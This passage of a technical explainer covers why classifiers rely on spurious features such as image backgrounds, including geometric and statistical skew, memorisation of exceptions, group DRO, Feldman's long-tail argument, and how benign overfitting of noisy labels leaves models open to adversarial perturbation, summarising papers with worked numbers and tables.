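and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The maximum-margin classifier keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every cow a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of at most −1. The size of the weights is their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

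For a cow on sand, w_core − w_sp + b must be at least 1. For a camel on sand, −w_core − w_sp + b must be at most −1. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 2 × w_core ≥ 2, so w_core must be at least 1. Setting w_core to 1 and both w_sp and b to 0 satisfies the conditions for all four inputs, and no smaller weights do. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight.

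This is true however strong the spurious correlation is, as long as it has exceptions. One photograph of a cow on sand among a thousand is enough, because only the cow's shape distinguishes it from the camels on sand.

Results differ on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues converted each MNIST digit into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the two classes, and added one number to represent the background. This task meets the same five constraints as the four-point example. At test time, the added number always indicated the wrong class. The maximum-margin classifier was less accurate when that number had been more strongly correlated with the class in training.

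### Geometric skew

All the cows in the four-point example have the same core feature, so the same weights fit one cow or a million. Handwritten digits vary more, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the weights needed to separate the classes using only the core features grew with the number of images, both on MNIST and on two classes of CIFAR-10. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

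This means that fitting the minority, the examples on which the background is misleading, takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference a geometric skew. Suppose a classifier that ignores the background and uses only the core features needs a norm of 10 to fit the majority, about the same to fit the whole dataset, and only 2 to fit the minority.

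The model could instead give the background a weight of 1. This alone puts every majority example at the required distance from the boundary. On the minority, the background pushes the score by 1 in the wrong direction, so the core features have to push it by 2 in the right direction. This doubles the norm of the core weights from 2 to 4, and the total norm is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The calculation assumes that the core weights don't push any majority example in the wrong direction. In the experiments, adding that condition barely changed the norm.

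The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm available, so its norm is at most 4.1. If its background weight is w_sp, the core features must supply the remaining 1 − w_sp on the majority, which takes a norm of at least 10 × (1 − w_sp), so w_sp is at least 0.59. Changing the background of a majority example shifts its score in the wrong direction by 2w_sp, which is at least 1.18. A cow with a score of exactly 1 would fall to −0.18 or lower, and the classifier would label it a camel.

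The general theorem uses r, the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all the examples. For a spurious feature with values of ±1, and leaving out some small terms:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.11, well below the 0.59 just calculated, because the theorem uses a simpler but less precise formula. The upper bound matters when the correlation is weak and the minority is therefore nearly as hard to fit as the whole dataset. At r = 0.9, it limits the background weight to at most 0.11.

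The theorem covers only linear classifiers. For neural networks, the researchers measured how far training moved the weights from their starting values, and this distance also grew with dataset size. They then added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 photographs. The line's colour matched the class in half of the training images. When the colour no longer predicted the class, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points or more.

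A similar failure occurred with photographs of cats and dogs, although colour was not correlated with the animal. The researchers tinted nearly all of the 18,000 training pictures blue and about 20 of them green. When they tinted every test picture green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Their explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a copy of the picture, which helps to identify the animal in the bluish pictures but has its sign reversed in the greenish ones. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training pictures were green.

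The clearest figures come from a small dataset on obesity, which records people's weight, height and habits. In the original data, whether someone mainly used public transport was only weakly related to the label, and a maximum-margin classifier made no mistakes on the test set. The researchers then selected 581 training examples in which public transport agreed with the label and only 10 in which it didn't. A classifier trained on these examples scored 99.5% on test examples where the two agreed and 57.2% where they disagreed.

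### Statistical skew

The four-point example has no geometric skew, but gradient descent still relies on the background for a long time. On an easy, linearly separable dataset, gradient descent eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, and Nagarajan and colleagues worked out how slowly. They used the exponential loss, which is e to the power of minus the score (with the score's sign reversed for camels) and behaves much like the logarithmic loss.

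At the start, every photograph has the same loss, so the first step depends only on averages. If the background agrees with the label on a share p = 0.9 of the photographs, this step increases the core weight in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. As the scores improve, the losses and the steps shrink. For infinitely small steps starting from zero, the weights have an exact formula, where t is the number of steps multiplied by their size:

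w_core = ½ × [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_sp = ½ × [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The table gives the background weight as a fraction of the core weight, calculated from this formula.

| Training time, t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

With a step size of 0.001, a time of 10,000 means ten million steps. The background weight never decreases. At p = 0.9 it rises towards 1.10 and levels off, so its share falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically.

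For any task that meets the five constraints and has no geometric skew, the researchers prove that the ratio of the background's contribution to the core feature's lies between two bounds, up to constant factors:

ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ≤ ratio ≤ ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t

Both bounds are zero when the background is uninformative (p = 0.5) and rise with the correlation. This second cause of reliance is called statistical skew because it depends on how often each kind of example occurs.

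Relying on the background doesn't always cause mistakes. In the four-point example, the core weight is always larger than the background weight, so moving a cow from grass to sand never changes the answer. To cause a mistake at p = 0.9 and t = 10,000, an adversary would need a background value about eight times as large as any in training. In tasks where the core feature puts some animals close to the boundary, a smaller change could be enough.

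To test the statistical skew separately in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated training examples, which changes how common an example is but not the geometry of the data. They took 30,000 MNIST images and made two versions of each, one with a background that matched the class and one with a background that didn't. The first training set had equal numbers of both versions. The second had the same images, but with enough copies of the matching versions to outnumber the others ten to one. The network trained on the second set was more vulnerable to changes in the background. A ResNet trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines gave the same result. Even the ResNet trained on the balanced set was not completely robust to changes in the line, so neural networks probably also fail for reasons that neither skew covers.

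The two skews need different remedies. Showing the minority examples more often during training removes the statistical skew but not the geometric skew, because copies don't make the minority harder to fit. A proposed remedy for the geometric skew is to require a larger margin on the minority. Both methods require someone to identify the minority examples first. Weight decay doesn't require this, and it helps training approach the maximum-margin classifier faster, but that classifier may also use the background.

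### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. Once it can classify most of the training photographs confidently from backgrounds such as grass and sand, the loss on those photographs is close to zero and they have little further effect on the parameters. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label that makes the input most likely, after allowing for how common each label is. It has to model the whole photograph, so it keeps learning after it has modelled the background.

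Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five standard benchmarks. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. Their classifier adds noise to the input, tries to remove it assuming each label in turn, and picks the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model to predict each comment word by word, given a marker for its label at the start. They trained every model from scratch and chose its settings by accuracy on the training distribution, without information about the shift.

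The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it means accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training images.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, same distribution | Generative, same distribution | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
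| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The improvement on Waterbirds is very large. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, which is a much simpler method, achieved most of the same gain, reaching 68.9% on the worst group and 94.1% overall. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8.1 points on the worst group but lost 10.8 overall, which would be a serious drawback in a comment filter.

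Model size probably does not explain the image results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network only 26 million, but Li and colleagues found that larger ordinary networks did no better. They also compared two language models of identical design on CivilComments. The ordinary version had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and the generative version 61.4%. Training the ordinary version to predict the text as well as the label did not help (35.4%), so the benefit seems to come from modelling the text separately for each label.

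Their gradient measurements support this explanation. On CivilComments, the ordinary model's gradients on majority examples soon shrank to almost zero, while the generative model's gradients rose slightly during training.

The advantage depends on a reliable core feature. Li and colleagues also tested simple linear versions of both approaches on artificial data in which the spurious feature was right 90% of the time. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative version gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas the ordinary version needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative version did worse both before and after the shift. The generative image classifiers are also very slow because they run the network many times for every possible label, and the researchers consider this much computation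 impractical at present. All five benchmarks use fixed test sets, so the results don't show how well these classifiers would resist an adversary who adapts to them.

### Large learning rates

A change that needs less computation is to raise the learning rate, which is the size of the steps in gradient descent. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates, up to the point where training became unstable or accuracy dropped sharply. In most cases, they trained each network until it classified every training example correctly.

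One of their datasets was Colored MNIST, in which the colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images but is uninformative in the test images. The test accuracy of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and was generally better at higher rates. All of these networks had fitted the training data perfectly, so the difference did not show in their training accuracy.

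A higher learning rate can make a big difference in some networks and almost none in others. Barsbey and colleagues made a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' dataset of digits joined to photographs. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched it in 90% of the training pictures. Across learning rates, ResNet18's accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%. A simpler, fully connected network stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%, even though its training data contained more pictures in which the digit did not match the label. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a larger network pretrained on ImageNet ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

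In the proposed mechanism, the network first learns the spurious cue, as networks tend to do early in training at any learning rate. Large steps then quickly increase the size of its scores, making it more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples from a two-class task, the cue is right for 97 and wrong for 3. If the two classes' scores differ by 1, the three exceptions account for about 11% of the total logarithmic loss. If the scores differ by 5, they account for about 96%. The exceptions then dominate the next step, which pushes the network away from the cue. With small steps, this push is weaker, and the network can keep the cue and memorise the exceptions.

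The statistical-skew theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes infinitely small steps. Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on the unbiased test images correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training. This fits the mechanism but doesn't prove it, and they say they have no complete explanation.

Other training settings matter besides the learning rate. In a separate comparison on Colored MNIST, ResNet18 reached 92.2% with the best learning rate, 91.8% with a loss function that emphasises difficult examples, and 91.2% with more momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Combining a high learning rate with weight decay raised accuracy to 94.3%. Barsbey and colleagues recommend first comparing any new defence against spurious features with ordinary training at a high learning rate, since a badly chosen rate can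 make ordinary training look much weaker than it is.

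## How can memorising exceptions hide a failure to learn the rule?

Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs of cows and camels have the usual background. A network that reads only the background gets the other 50 wrong, a training error of 5%. If it also memorises those 50, its training error falls to zero. It still gets about 5% of new photographs from the same source wrong, because it has memorised only the old exceptions. If an adversary always picks the unusual background, the network gets every new photograph wrong.

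Memorisation removed some of the evidence of this weakness but did not cause it, since the background rule alone would fail on the same photographs. A developer who looked through the 50 original training mistakes would have found only cows on sand and camels on grass. Once the network has memorised those exceptions, the developer sees a perfect training score and 95% accuracy on a same-distribution test. The held-out mistakes follow the same pattern, but someone has to sort them by background to notice it.

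### Why training can finish without the core feature

Bayat and colleagues argue that memorisation also contributes to the failure. In their model, each input combines a core feature (the animal), a spurious feature (the background) and example-specific features. The example-specific features are random numbers that differ between photographs and are unrelated to the animal or the background, like pixel noise. A factor γ makes the spurious feature larger than the core feature, so gradient descent learns the spurious feature faster.

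They first trained a classifier on data without example-specific features, with γ = 5 and a background that matched the animal in 90% of the examples. The classifier initially relied on the background and soon classified the majority almost perfectly. Under the logarithmic loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The majority therefore had little further effect, while the exceptions had a large one. Only the core feature, the animal, could separate the exceptions from the majority, so training moved the boundary until the classifier relied on it. The classifier then did well on new exceptions too.

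When the researchers gave each example its own random numbers as extra features, training began in the same way, but the classifier could now use those numbers to fit each exception. As the loss went to zero, the exceptions stopped influencing training, and the classifier still relied on the background.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why memorising can be the easier solution. Like the maximum-margin classifiers discussed earlier, the model in this example has the smallest weights that give every training photograph a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The core feature is ±1 and the background is ±5. Each photograph's example-specific features have a squared length of 1,000 and do not overlap with any other photograph's.

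- Using only the animal takes a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1.
- Using the background takes a weight of 0.2, with a squared norm of 0.04. This gives the 950 usual photographs a score of 1 and the 50 exceptions a score of −1. Raising one exception's score by 2 through its own features adds 2²/1,000 = 0.004, so all 50 add 0.2. The total is 0.24.

The smallest solution mixes the two. The animal contributes 0.18 to the score and the background 0.71, and memorisation supplies the rest. A new cow on sand scores 0.18 − 0.71 = −0.53, so the classifier labels it a camel. If half of the training photographs had the unusual background, the smallest solution would give the background no weight. The example is an extreme case of geometric skew, in which memorising the minority adds little to the size of the solution.

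### The theorem and its conditions

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model trained with the logarithmic loss and weight decay. The number of examples n grows without limit, while the strength of the weight decay shrinks to zero, but more slowly than 1/√n. The background must match the label in more than 50.1% of the training examples. The classifier then fits every training example. If the example-specific features shrink to nothing, its answers on new inputs approach the true labels. If they don't, its answers approach whatever label the background suggests, as long as two further conditions hold:

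- The number of example-specific features, d, is much larger than log n, so that different examples' features barely overlap.
- γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where σ is the standard deviation of each example-specific feature and m is the number of majority examples.

On a test where the background is random, the second outcome means an accuracy of 50%.

The proof supports a narrower claim than this. It assumes that the core and spurious features are noiseless, and its last step relies on a theorem from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That theorem requires the minority to be less than a tenth of the data and d to be at least a constant times k × log(3n), where k is the number of minority examples. For 1,000 examples with 50 exceptions, log n is about 7, but k × log(3n) is about 400, before multiplying by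 the unspecified constant. The result is therefore safest to apply only when the minority is small and there are enough example-specific features to memorise all of it.

Puli and colleagues explain why having so many features helps a classifier memorise exceptions. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a variance of 1. Adding one example's features to the weights, with the sign of its label, raises that example's score by about 10,000 but typically changes another example's score by only about 100, in either direction. The classifier can therefore correct the exceptions without disturbing the majority.

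A model can memorise exceptions instead of learning the rule even when it has fewer parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of them, and a core feature agreed in all of them. After 50,000 passes through the data, the loss was around one billionth and the training accuracy was 100%. When they reversed the spurious correlation, test accuracy was below 40%. The model was right on about 90% of the new examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and on about 30% of those where it didn't.

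A classifier that relies only on a perfect core feature can give every example the same score. Ordinary training keeps rewarding higher scores and allows the majority's scores to be much larger than the minority's. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that start to rise again once a score passes a threshold. For the linear task, they prove that if there are more examples than features, a classifier that gives all the training examples equal scores uses only the core feature.

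### Waterbirds and group DRO

The standard test for this failure is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and placed them on land or water backgrounds from another. The label is the kind of bird, and most birds appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up just 56 of the 4,795 training images, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the 5,794 test images have a different balance of groups, so average test accuracy depends on how researchers weight the groups.

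Sagawa and colleagues used the dataset to study group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO minimises the highest of the groups' losses instead of the average loss, so every training example needs a group label. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard settings, and then with measures that stop it from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

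| Method | Settings | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Group DRO | Standard | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Ordinary training | Strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 95.7 |
| Group DRO | Strong weight decay | 97.5 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Ordinary training | Stopped early | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |
| Group DRO | Stopped early | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.2 |

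With standard settings, both networks classified every training image correctly in every group. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. It still did better than ordinary training on Waterbirds, but on the CelebA portraits both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

Strong weight decay made the exceptions much harder to memorise. With ordinary training, the network failed to fit most of them, and its accuracy on the worst group fell even lower. But the failure was now visible in the training data, where the network got almost two thirds of that group wrong. Group DRO could use those mistakes to correct the network, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. So preventing memorisation is not enough on its own to make a network learn the rule, and training must also penalise mistakes on the minority heavily.

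Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, at 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to 1/√(group size) to each group's loss, to make training fit the small groups more tightly. With this term and a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average.

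### Finding the exceptions with held-out predictions

Group DRO needs to know the background of every training image. Memorisation-aware training, proposed by Bayat and colleagues, uses held-out predictions instead. It first trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that exaggerates their reliance on easy cues. Each network then predicts labels for the half it did not see, so it cannot have memorised the answers. A network that has learned the background rule will mislabel the exceptions.

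The method next works out how often each held-out prediction is right and uses this to assign a probability to every label. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities to a new network's scores during training. Suppose the held-out predictions in the opening example always follow the background. The label "cow" then gets a probability of 0.95 for a cow on grass and 0.05 for a cow on sand. Before the new network has learned anything, the loss is 0.05 on each usual photograph and 3.0 on each exception. The 50 exceptions therefore account for about 75% of the total loss, compared with 5% at the start of ordinary training. Learning the background does little to reduce the new network's loss, because the added term already supplies that information.

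The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious cue is a negation word such as "never". The researchers used group labels on separate validation data to choose the settings for ordinary training, memorisation-aware training and Group DRO. Of these, only Group DRO also used group labels for the training data.

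| Dataset | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 90.4 / 88.1 | 90.2 / 86.5 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.4 / 90.5 | 93.1 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 79.4 / 74.6 | 80.6 / 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 / 69.5 | 84.3 / 74.0 | 84.2 / 73.8 |

The gains over ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA are large. The small lead over group DRO is less convincing, because Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds with their own version of group DRO, well above both results here. The drop of seven points in average accuracy on Waterbirds is also uncertain. When Bayat and colleagues chose the settings without group labels, ordinary training averaged only 83.5%, with 66.4% on the worst group. That is a large fall for the same method, so they may have computed the averages differently.

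To check whether their method reduced memorisation, they estimated each training example's self-influence (another name for Feldman's memorisation score) using a technique that avoids retraining. The minority groups had higher scores than the majority under ordinary training, but with memorisation-aware training the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. Group DRO also lowered them somewhat, particularly for waterbirds on land. These results fit the proposed mechanism but can't establish it, because any method that teaches a network to recognise the bird would lower the scores of waterbirds on land. The network could then label each of those images correctly without having trained on it.

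It is also unclear how long the effect would last if training continued. In a small demonstration with a linear classifier, Bayat and colleagues found that giving some examples less weight changed the path of training but not where it ended. Adding a shift to the scores changed the end point, but that shift grew with the size of the classifier's weights. In the method itself, the shift for each example is fixed, so it could become negligible if the scores grew very large. The researchers stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation data was highest, which may have prevented this.

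### Why larger models can do worse on the minority

If memorisation lets a network avoid learning the core feature, a network with more capacity to memorise could do worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by varying model size while giving the minority groups extra weight in training.

On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Larger networks made no training mistakes, but their test error on the worst group rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on different numbers of random features. The best used only 90 features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while those large enough to fit all the training data had an error of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets,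 so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models. Without the extra weight on minority groups, worst-group error was high at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Their explanation applies when the core feature is noisy. If that feature equals ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses it alone mislabels about 159 of 1,000 examples and has to memorise them. A classifier that uses the background rule from the opening example has to memorise only 50. A small model cannot memorise either set, so when the minority has extra weight, using the core feature gives a lower training loss than using the background rule.

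They confirmed both parts of this explanation on artificial data. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the groups were of equal size, or when the spurious feature carried no information. They also proved that adding enough noise features to a linear model can raise its worst-group error from below a quarter to at least two thirds. The proof assumes that the minority makes up at most one example in 2,001.

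Sagawa and colleagues therefore deleted most of the majority examples, so that all four groups were the same size. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had an error of 15.1% on the worst group and 11.1% on average. The best small network, trained on all the data with extra weight on the minority, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Extra weight fails with a large model because the model can fit the minority perfectly at any weight. Deleting majority examples works because the background rule then saves the model little memorisation. However, Sagawa and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more robust to some other kinds of shift.

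Choosing the right examples to delete normally requires group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It trains a first network to exaggerate the spurious cue by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for that network. It then trains a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its output scores, much as in memorisation-aware training. Each example's average loss during training serves as a proxy for its memorisation score that takes little compute to calculate, and the two networks give separate memorisation scores for the background and the bird. The method keeps examples that are hard for the first network, which are mostly exceptions, and fills the remaining places from the rest.

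An ordinary network trained on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images, reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group and 92.8% on average. The same kind of network trained on all the images reached 81.2% on the worst group and 98.0% on average. A random 10% gave only 62.2% on the worst group, so the choice of images matters. But a random selection balanced with the true group labels gave 92.7%, slightly more than the new method's 91.9%. The benefit therefore probably comes mostly from balancing the groups, which Fazla and Hashemi's method does almost as well without those labels.

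The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also varies widely with the details of training. On Waterbirds it is 60.0% in one of these papers, 72.6% in another and 81.2% in a third, so a small difference between remedies from separate papers is little evidence that one is better.

### The case for memorising rare examples

Deleting or discounting memorised examples can reduce accuracy, because some contain information that a learner cannot get any other way. Feldman argues that a learner has to memorise such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

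He starts by observing that a class such as "bird" contains many types, which differ by species, viewpoint and setting. A few types are common, and a long tail are rare. Suppose that a learner cannot label a type reliably until it has seen an example, and that seeing one helps it label others of the same type. In a training set of n examples, many types will appear exactly once.

Some of these single examples come from types with a frequency of around 1/n. Memorising one of them improves accuracy on its whole type, which reduces the error by about 1/n. Others come from types so rare that they will almost never appear again, so memorising them gains almost nothing. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from one example, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the first. The same reasoning can justify memorising some wrong labels, provided that the observed label is still the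 one most likely to be right.

Feldman's theorem measures the cost of refusing to do this:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a type, given that exactly one example of it is in the training set. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. He finds that τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their type. With ten equally common classes, a learner that can only guess the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong. This adds about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to the best possible error of about 15%.

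There is some practical evidence that preventing memorisation lowers accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the result, so it prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. But private training also adds noise, which could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

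Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly. They removed the ImageNet training examples with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6 points. The difference is small, but if memorised examples were mostly useless, removing them would have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

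They also looked for pairs in which memorising one training image made the network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had this much influence. In most pairs, the two images looked alike, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, where the digits vary less and each class has many examples, memorisation mattered much less.

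*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks and also supported the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

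### When memorisation helps and when it hurts

The two arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about what can be learned from the rest of the data. Feldman's argument applies when the other examples do not reveal the label of a rare one. Bayat and colleagues' argument applies when they do, but the learner uses an easier cue and memorises the exceptions. In the opening example, the 950 usual photographs are enough to learn what a cow looks like, so Feldman's theory does not require the network to memorise a cow on sand.

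The arguments also differ in what the learner memorises. Remembering a rare breed of cow by its horns helps the learner recognise the next cow of that breed, whereas remembering a photograph by its pixel noise doesn't help with new photographs. The memorisation score is high in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind can be, which is why Feldman and Zhang examined how each memorised image affected results on test images, and why tests on Waterbirds report accuracy for the worst group separately.

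Real networks can memorise exceptions and also learn something general from them. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% when it fitted the exceptions and 21.3% when strong weight decay kept it from fitting most of them. Weight decay changes other things too, but this suggests that fitting the exceptions taught the network something useful about new ones. The 60.0% was still much worse than the 84.6% that group DRO achieved with the same strong weight decay.

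Even useful memorisation gives limited protection against an adversary who can choose which types of animal to send. Memorising a rare type helps a learner classify that type, but not types missing from the training set. In Feldman's example with ten classes, the best possible learner has a 15% error rate, all from types it has never seen and can only guess at. An adversary who sends only those types raises the learner's error rate to 90%.

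## Can a classifier fit noisy labels, test well and still be open to attack?

The exceptions in Waterbirds are unusual, but their labels are correct. Many datasets also contain label noise, meaning examples with wrong labels, such as a photograph of a cow marked "camel". A large network can interpolate such a dataset, meaning it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Often the network still does well on a test from the same distribution, although classical statistics would lead us to expect many mistakes. This is called benign overfitting.

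Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) proved in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* that two-layer neural networks can overfit benignly. Their data come from two well-separated classes, and an adversary may corrupt a constant fraction of the training labels. Gradient descent fits every label, yet the test error is about as low as any method could guarantee. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such results for neural networks need far more input dimensions than training examples.

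A classifier can do all three, as an artificial example shows. The classifier labels every photograph correctly except the exact ones that are mislabelled in the training set, to which it gives their wrong training labels. It therefore fits every training label, and its error on a test from the same distribution is still zero because a new photograph almost never matches an old one pixel for pixel. But an adversary who can turn a new photograph into one of the mislabelled ones can cause a mistake, so the classifier's robustness depends on how close the new photograph is to the nearest mislabelled one.

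### Why every input can end up near a wrong label

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a theorem about this distance that applies to any classifier that fits all its training labels. Suppose that many of the inputs fall into a set of dense regions, ζ. Each region is a ball of radius ρ, and all inputs in the same ball have the same true label. Together, the balls hold at least a share c₁ of the training distribution, and each holds at least c₂/|ζ|, where |ζ| is the number of balls. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the number of training examples m satisfies

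m ≥ |ζ| / (η × c₂) × ln(|ζ| / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's robust error is at least c₁ when the adversary can move inputs by up to 2ρ.

The proof first shows that every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled training example. A random training example falls in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least η × c₂/|ζ|. For m this large, the chance that no training example does so is at most δ/|ζ|. Summed over all the balls, the chance that at least one ball has no mislabelled example is therefore at most δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so if every ball contains a mislabelled example, every new input in a ball is within 2ρ of one. The classifier gives that example its wrong label, so moving the new input there causes a mistake.

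Suppose ten equally likely regions together hold all the inputs, so that c₁ = c₂ = 1. With 1% wrong labels and 95% confidence, the formula gives 1,000 × ln(200), or about 5,300 examples. About 53 of these are wrongly labelled, roughly five per region. Every new input then lies within 2ρ of an error, so the robust error is 100%, whatever the model and however low its ordinary error. If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the formula gives about 53,000 examples. More data usually narrows the generalisation gap, but here it also adds wrong labels that the adversary can exploit.

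A classifier can avoid this if it can't fit the noise. Sanyal and colleagues built a case where the inputs are points on a line, all close to whole numbers. The true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number include an odd number of ones. Any classifier that uses this kind of rule gives the same label to everything near a given whole number, so it can't fit a wrong label among right ones. With enough data, the best-fitting classifier of this kind makes no mistakes on new inputs, even when an adversary moves them by just under a quarter. A classifier made of intervals can fit every label by putting a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. It can still have no ordinary error, but its robust error is at least 10%.

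### Experiments with added noise

To test the idea on neural networks, Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to them. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network, and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while limiting how much each pixel can change. They set the limit at a quarter of the full brightness range, and a change of that size is easy to see.

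With little pixel noise, the copies of each digit were almost identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its robust error stayed low. With more pixel noise, it could tell the copies apart and memorise the wrong labels. Test error then rose with the share of wrong labels, and robust error rose faster. At the highest level of pixel noise, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise while robust error jumped.

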